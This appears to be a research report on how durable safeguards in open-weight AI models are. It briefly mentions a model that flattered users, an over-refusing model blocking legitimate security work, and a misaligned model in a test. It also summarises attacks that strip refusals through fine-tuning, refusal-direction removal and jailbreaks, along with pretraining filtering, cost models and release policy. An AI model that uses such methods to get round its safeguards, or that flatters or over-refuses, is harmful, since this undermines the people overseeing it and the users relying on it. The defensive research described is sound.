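*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps at most. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since 10,000 examples at 32 per step is only about 313 steps. TAR's early claim was in steps, however, and Qi and colleagues attacked it for 1,000 steps rather than 5,000.

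### TamperBench and simpler attacks

TamperBench makes these comparisons more consistent. Hossain and colleagues tested each of 21 models against nine attacks. For each pairing, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

This limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant but too damaged to be of much use. Without the limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's general score from 59% to 18%. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, on the same basis as in the jailbreak-tuning experiments.

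Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test, against about 45% for the undefended model, partly because it failed to follow the requested answer format.

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defenses on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better against a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. It could help a company that accidentally fine-tunes a model on slightly contaminated data. But against a full-strength attack, every tuned defense still left a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

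Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but preliminary tests suggest that size alone offers no protection. An undefended Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 after a fine-tuning attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

Many of these defenses assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues instead removed the refusal direction from models defended with SEAM and TAR. Against SEAM, this attack succeeded on 73% of one set of harmful requests and 96% of another. Against TAR, the rates were 26% and more than 60%. They then trained models to resist the attack, but the training reduced its success rates by only 10% to 20%.

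*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in three models, including one whose developers had built safety into pretraining. It recommends testing every model before release against attacks on its prompts, activations and weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology by filtering their training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how the researchers filtered the data.

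The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for a list of suspicious terms. Documents with fewer than two such terms go straight into the training data, as about 92% did in pretraining. A small classifier then examines the rest, removes text on the target subjects and keeps ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

For pretraining, the researchers removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the total, without using the classifier. This removed many harmless documents too, but they observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They used the classifier only for one version, in a later training phase.

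The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of the post-training defenses in the comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breakers, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects. This is probably because the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker had to teach them the dangerous material.

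The result still has a practical limit, since the full attack took only about 17 hours on two specialized chips. The researchers used harmless substitutes for weapons knowledge and tested multiple-choice answers, not whether a model could help someone complete a dangerous project. Their main test was also flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone.

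Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing facts. The researchers created 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers made them worse at using the supplied facts, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and supplied facts.

An attacker may therefore be able to use a search tool to replace some of the missing knowledge. Human experts search more effectively than beginners, so a model without that knowledge might also search less well, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Teaching the model false facts didn't solve the problem either. When O'Brien and colleagues added documents with incorrect biology, the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects often improved.

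### How thoroughly to filter

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Both models were first trained to stop refusing. Gpt-oss then did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest, so halving those datasets had no substantial effect.

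This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because OpenAI reduced some biology data while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole category. If 1,000 documents contain a fact, removing half leaves 500 chances to learn it, while removing 99% leaves ten. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini mainly tests the effect of halving the data rather than the hazard filter, and the models may differ in other ways.

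In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a biography contains one paragraph of medical advice, this method can remove the advice and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents reduced the effective computation about 30-fold. These figures measure how little medicine the models learned, not how hard it would be to teach them afterward. Against fine-tuning attacks, token filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

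In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a much smaller advantage for token filtering, but a larger one for actively suppressing knowledge during pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

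| Method | Tokens needed, model with 113 million weights | Tokens needed, model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| RMU, applied after training on filtered documents | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing knowledge during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the larger model, suppression increased the number of tokens needed about 20-fold compared with filtering alone, to 2.09 million, but that is still only about 0.01% of the tokens in the model's pretraining. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Suppression also made the model worse at biology, though less so than at medicine.

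These token counts are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but that paper measured whether larger models could answer specialized questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical text. A model may quickly learn a field's style and vocabulary without learning many of its facts.

Some developers of biological AI models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2's data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The study was the first to test how well filtering withstands tampering in biological models.

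### Confining or discarding knowledge

Filtering requires a developer to identify the dangerous material before training. Gradient routing is meant to reduce this requirement by confining the model's knowledge of a subject to a chosen part of the network. Training on text labeled as dangerous mainly changes the weights in that part, which the developer can remove before release. Rathi and Radford explain that gradient routing could in principle tolerate imperfect labels, because what the model learns from unlabeled material on the same subject might also end up in that part.

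A developer could publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes being able to produce both as an advantage over filtering. But gradient routing protects the published model only if the knowledge stays in the removable part, because fine-tuning might recover any useful traces that spread elsewhere.

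To address this problem through distillation, a developer first suppresses unwanted knowledge in an existing model, which is called unlearning, then trains a new model to imitate it. The original may still contain hidden traces of that knowledge, but the new model learns only from the original's outputs and doesn't inherit its weights. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues showing that such a model can match one trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, those experiments used models with at most 500 million weights and fine-tuning attacks of up to 500 steps. Distillation also requires training another model, and any dangerous information in the original's outputs could pass to the new one.

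### Which harms this suits

These methods work best against harm that requires specialized knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole field of science or engineering, but they report less success with narrower scientific topics. One possible reason is that a model can work out the missing facts from related texts.

Filtering is much less effective at preventing a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Researchers who filtered toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a fact comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge. A model may also need to recognize harmful behavior to avoid it.

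Ignorance therefore doesn't give a model good values. A model that knows nothing about viruses can still deceive its user, cheat on a task or write a threatening message. It still needs alignment training, and filtering its training data doesn't necessarily make that training harder. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered data.

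Hacking is a difficult case for filtering because the knowledge needed to attack software is also useful for protecting it. A model that can't recognize a vulnerability can't help a programmer fix it, and removing the relevant text from the training data might make the model worse at programming overall. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit such skills. Developers could instead offer strong cybersecurity models only as a hosted service for vetted users, but that wouldn't help someone who wants to defend a system with an open-weight model.

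### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would train several large models on data that differs only in how thoroughly the developer filtered it. The developer could also suppress the dangerous subject during pretraining in one group, store it in a removable part of the model in another, and add a durable refusal defense to a third. Outside teams would attack every model with the same budget, using fine-tuning, changes to activations, prompts and search tools. They would report both the most successful run and the average, and the steps, tokens, computation and specialized data each attack required.

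Researchers should measure whether an attacked model helps people complete realistic but harmless tasks similar to the dangerous ones. Otherwise a defense could appear to work because it damages the model, or an attack could appear to work because the model complies, even if its help isn't useful. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models with the same search tool would also show how much of the missing knowledge an attacker can replace by searching.

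If filtered models remained much less helpful after these attacks and the advantage of filtering grew with model size, developers would have a strong reason to leave dangerous fields out of the training data for open-weight models. If a search tool or a modest amount of fine-tuning closed most of the gap, filtering would do little more than delay attackers. A refusal defense would have to pass the same tests without the large losses of ability seen with TAR. For hacking, researchers would also need to measure defensive skills, since a filter that removes them along with offensive skills wouldn't solve the problem.

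## How durable alignment has to be

A determined attacker can undo every safeguard that researchers have so far built into a model's weights. Developers therefore have to decide how much resistance is enough, which depends on who can change the model. A chatbot's users can only send it messages, while someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it in private for as long as they like.

Alignment is durable enough against a particular group if weakening it would take more resources than the group is willing to spend, or if other safeguards would still prevent the harm after the group had weakened it.

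### What each group can change

Defenses outside the AI company, such as email scanners and checks on orders of biological materials, apply to every group in the table.

| Who | The developer's safeguards that remain | What the weights must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users of a hosted model | All of them | Jailbreaks, but no changes to the weights |
| Customers who fine-tune a hosted model | Data screening, classifiers, monitors and account checks | Ordinary fine-tuning, and harmful training data that the screening misses |
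| Staff who run a model with safeguards off | Whichever ones they leave on, such as a sandbox | The loss of trained refusals, without new harmful behavior |
| Thieves of the weights | None | Everything a skilled group can try |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | None, unless the downloader installs them | Accidental damage by honest users and deliberate tampering by others |

For ordinary users of a hosted model, a developer can make up for weak alignment with classifiers and correct the model later, as OpenAI did when it rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall the copies. An open-weight model's alignment therefore has to last as long as people use the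 copies, rather than only until the next correction, as in a hosted model.

Most customers who fine-tune a hosted model mean no harm, so its alignment mainly has to survive ordinary training data. The developer keeps the customized version on its own computers and can test it before the customer uses it. Deliberate attacks matter less than with an open-weight model because the developer's other safeguards still apply.

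Staff who turn safeguards off for a test usually mean no harm, so the main danger is misalignment, as in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A model in a hacking test should be willing to attack the practice target but not a real company. Removing its refusals must therefore leave its other good habits intact, and researchers have hardly tested whether it does.

Anyone skilled enough to steal a leading model's weights can probably fine-tune them too, so durable refusals might only delay a thief. Preventing the theft is more useful, which depends on the developer's computer security rather than the model's alignment.

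An open-weight model's alignment has to withstand different things from honest and dishonest users. A hospital that wants a reliable assistant has no reason to remove the alignment, so it only has to survive the hospital's own fine-tuning. Someone who wants help with a weapon will try every available method to remove it. The alignment could therefore be durable enough to prevent misalignment when honest people use the model, but do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

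### A cost test

Suppose that removing a safeguard costs an attacker R, and that getting the same ability elsewhere costs A. The alternative might be another model or a hired expert. The attacker will choose the cheaper option, so the safeguard adds at most

min(R, A)

to the cost of an attack. The table applies this to an open-weight model that refuses to help with hacking. All the figures are invented.

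| Situation | Cost of removal | Cost of the alternative | Most the safeguard adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar model with weak safeguards is available | $200,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The developer makes the safeguard twice as hard to remove | $400,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| No similar model is available | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| No similar model is available, but someone publishes a copy without the safeguard | $50 | $1,000,000 | $50 |

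If an attacker is willing to spend $100,000, the safeguard works only when no similar model with weak protection is available and nobody has published a copy with the safeguard removed. Making the safeguard twice as hard to remove doesn't help if the attacker can use a similar model instead. One person who removes it and shares the result can also end its protection against everyone else.

Real removal costs seem to be much closer to $50 than to $200,000. Casper and colleagues observe that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which ran for 17 hours on two chips, would cost about $100, assuming a rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

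Running the model can cost as much as altering it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get through a simulated attack on a company's network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For an attacker planning many attempts, an extra $50 to alter the model would add little to the total cost.

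The price of computing isn't the only obstacle, however. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for suitable training data hinders attackers. The data for removing refusals is easy to get, but an attacker who wants to teach a model a missing field of science may need expertise to assemble the data. Effort matters too. Some people who would type a harmful request into a chatbot wouldn't bother to find and install an altered model, so even a weak safeguard may stop them.

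### How soon an alternative appears

The cost of an alternative depends largely on how soon someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on a general index of ability, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

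Other estimates are mostly longer. The research organization Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January 2026. For hacking, AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

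The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that companies hosting open-weight models may run them in ways that reduce their performance, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

If open-weight models lack durable safeguards, the protections on a hosted model keep a new ability from most attackers for only months. AISI sees those months as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

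### Altered copies and missing tests

Leading open-weight models have had weak safeguards even before anyone altered them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models, but those models had their safeguards on, so the comparison doesn't show that alignment is harder to remove from Claude's weights. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

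Government tests support the same conclusion. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive hacking at all.

People who meet a refusal often don't need to remove the model's safeguards themselves, because they can download a copy from which someone else has removed them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed their safeguards. The count relies on labels that uploaders chose, and it doesn't show how capable the models were or how many people used them.

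Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into computers or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, while similar models stayed up. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but that offering altered models to everyone is a different matter. The cost test supports this distinction, because taking down a copy might raise an attacker's costs by only tens of dollars, which would matter to casual users but not to a criminal group.

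Few developers report testing a model against tampering before they publish it. In a survey dated October 2025, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from that year, each from a different organization. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing against tampering, and none mentioned training the model to resist it. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it. Casper and colleagues add that companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models.

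### OpenAI's worst-case test

In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker would remove the model's refusals, and asked how dangerous the model could then become. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero while preserving its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology, the model practiced using a web browser and worked on specialist problems, such as finding errors the researchers had introduced into laboratory procedures. For hacking, it practiced on puzzles from security competitions.

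OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company wanted to answer two questions before release:

1. Could an attacker bring the model up to the company's "High" level of risk? In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.
2. Would publishing the model significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models?

On the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It also did worse at hacking. On the second question, the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 on external biology tests when both could browse the web. But on most biology tests, another open-weight model already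 scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI answered no to both questions and published the model.

Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The first answer depends on the training methods OpenAI had in August 2025, but attackers can apply better methods to the same weights for years afterward.

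A model that passes this kind of test doesn't need durable refusals for the harms the test covers. If the model fails, the developer has to either show that some safeguard would survive tampering or withhold the weights.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, is less specific. Its July 2025 safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. It gives fine-tuning attacks as an example and says developers should take account of how they release the model, but it doesn't specify how many training steps or how much attacker spending a safeguard must withstand. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and therefore encourages safeguards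 before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Refusal defenses have done poorly in outside tests, so the developer of a dangerous open-weight model would struggle to show that refusals alone were robust enough.

### Withhold, delay or publish

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the case for withholding the most dangerous models. In April 2026 the company announced that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but also that GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone within about five months. Withholding Mythos therefore gave the selected defenders extra time, but it couldn't permanently keep attackers from getting similar abilities.

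It also left out most other defenders. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers gained an open-weight model close to the leading models while defenders could not use the best closed one. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a public policy institute, raises a broader objection. She considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

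Releasing a model in stages is a compromise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. The delay gave the partners time to look for problems, but Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that it didn't produce strong safeguards.

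Casper and colleagues describe release stages that would reveal more about a model before it is fully published. Before publishing any of the model, a developer could let customers fine-tune a hosted version on any data they choose, to learn how people would misuse it. Alternatively, the developer could publish part of the network and keep the rest on its own computers, so that nobody else could run the whole model independently. However, passing data between the two parts would slow the model down, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part.

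Özcan and colleagues would make how openly each model is released depend on evidence that its developer can control the risks. The main obstacle they identify is that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Unless developers follow common rules, attackers can get whatever the least cautious one releases.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data could make some models safe enough to publish without relying on refusals, though this works better for biology than for hacking.

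Another approach is to judge a new model only by the risk it adds beyond what is already available. OpenAI gave this added risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because the company could do little after publication. The cost test supports this reasoning, since a safeguard adds little when a similar unprotected model is available. But small increases can accumulate. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more capable than they were before it, no single release looks important, but together they make attackers about 63% more capable (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

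Supporters of publishing weights emphasize the benefits to users. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on a version that no company can alter or withdraw. Some safety research also requires the weights. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Hugging Face's defenders turned to an open-weight model in July after hosted models blocked their requests. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

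In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise China will dominate the field. Honest users might well choose a safer American model, which would reduce accidents, but attackers would still choose whichever capable model had the weakest safeguards.

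People disagree about how much harm publishing model weights has done so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that publishing even Mythos would have accelerated existing cyber risks rather than created a new level of danger. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it.

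The disclosures are ambiguous evidence. They show that people are finding more flaws, but companies can fix the flaws that are disclosed. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Lambert describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

The case for publishing therefore depends partly on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn from a model. If companies can fix software faster than attackers exploit it, publishing a hacking model might help defenders more than attackers. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software updates, so this argument is weaker for a model that could help someone create a dangerous virus.

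### The cost of resisting correction

Making a model hard to change also makes its mistakes hard to correct. A defense against fine-tuning affects training whatever the trainer's purpose. Suppose a developer publishes a tamper-resistant model that wrongly refuses to analyze attack code. A hospital's security team would have as much trouble training out that mistake as a criminal would have training out a useful refusal.

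The developer can reduce this problem for itself by keeping a copy of the model from before it added tamper resistance. It can then correct that copy and add the resistance again. People who have downloaded the model can't do this, so they would have to wait for a new release. Keeping an unprotected copy also creates a risk, since a thief would want that version most.

Making a model's whole character resistant to change would make mistakes in its goals more serious, because any bad goal the developer had missed would become resistant too. Retraining the model after an alarm, as Anthropic's bumpers approach requires, would then be harder. A developer should therefore add resistance only after auditing the model, and limit it to specific protections such as refusals to help with weapons. Claude's constitution gives priority to human oversight for a similar reason.

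Researchers could measure this tradeoff by testing legitimate corrections alongside attacks. Suppose removing a refusal and correcting an unrelated mistake each cost $50 without a defense. A defense that raises the cost of removal to $5,000 and the cost of correction to $100 makes tampering 100 times as expensive but correction only twice as expensive. A defense that raises both costs to $5,000 makes the model's mistakes as expensive to correct as its refusals are to remove.
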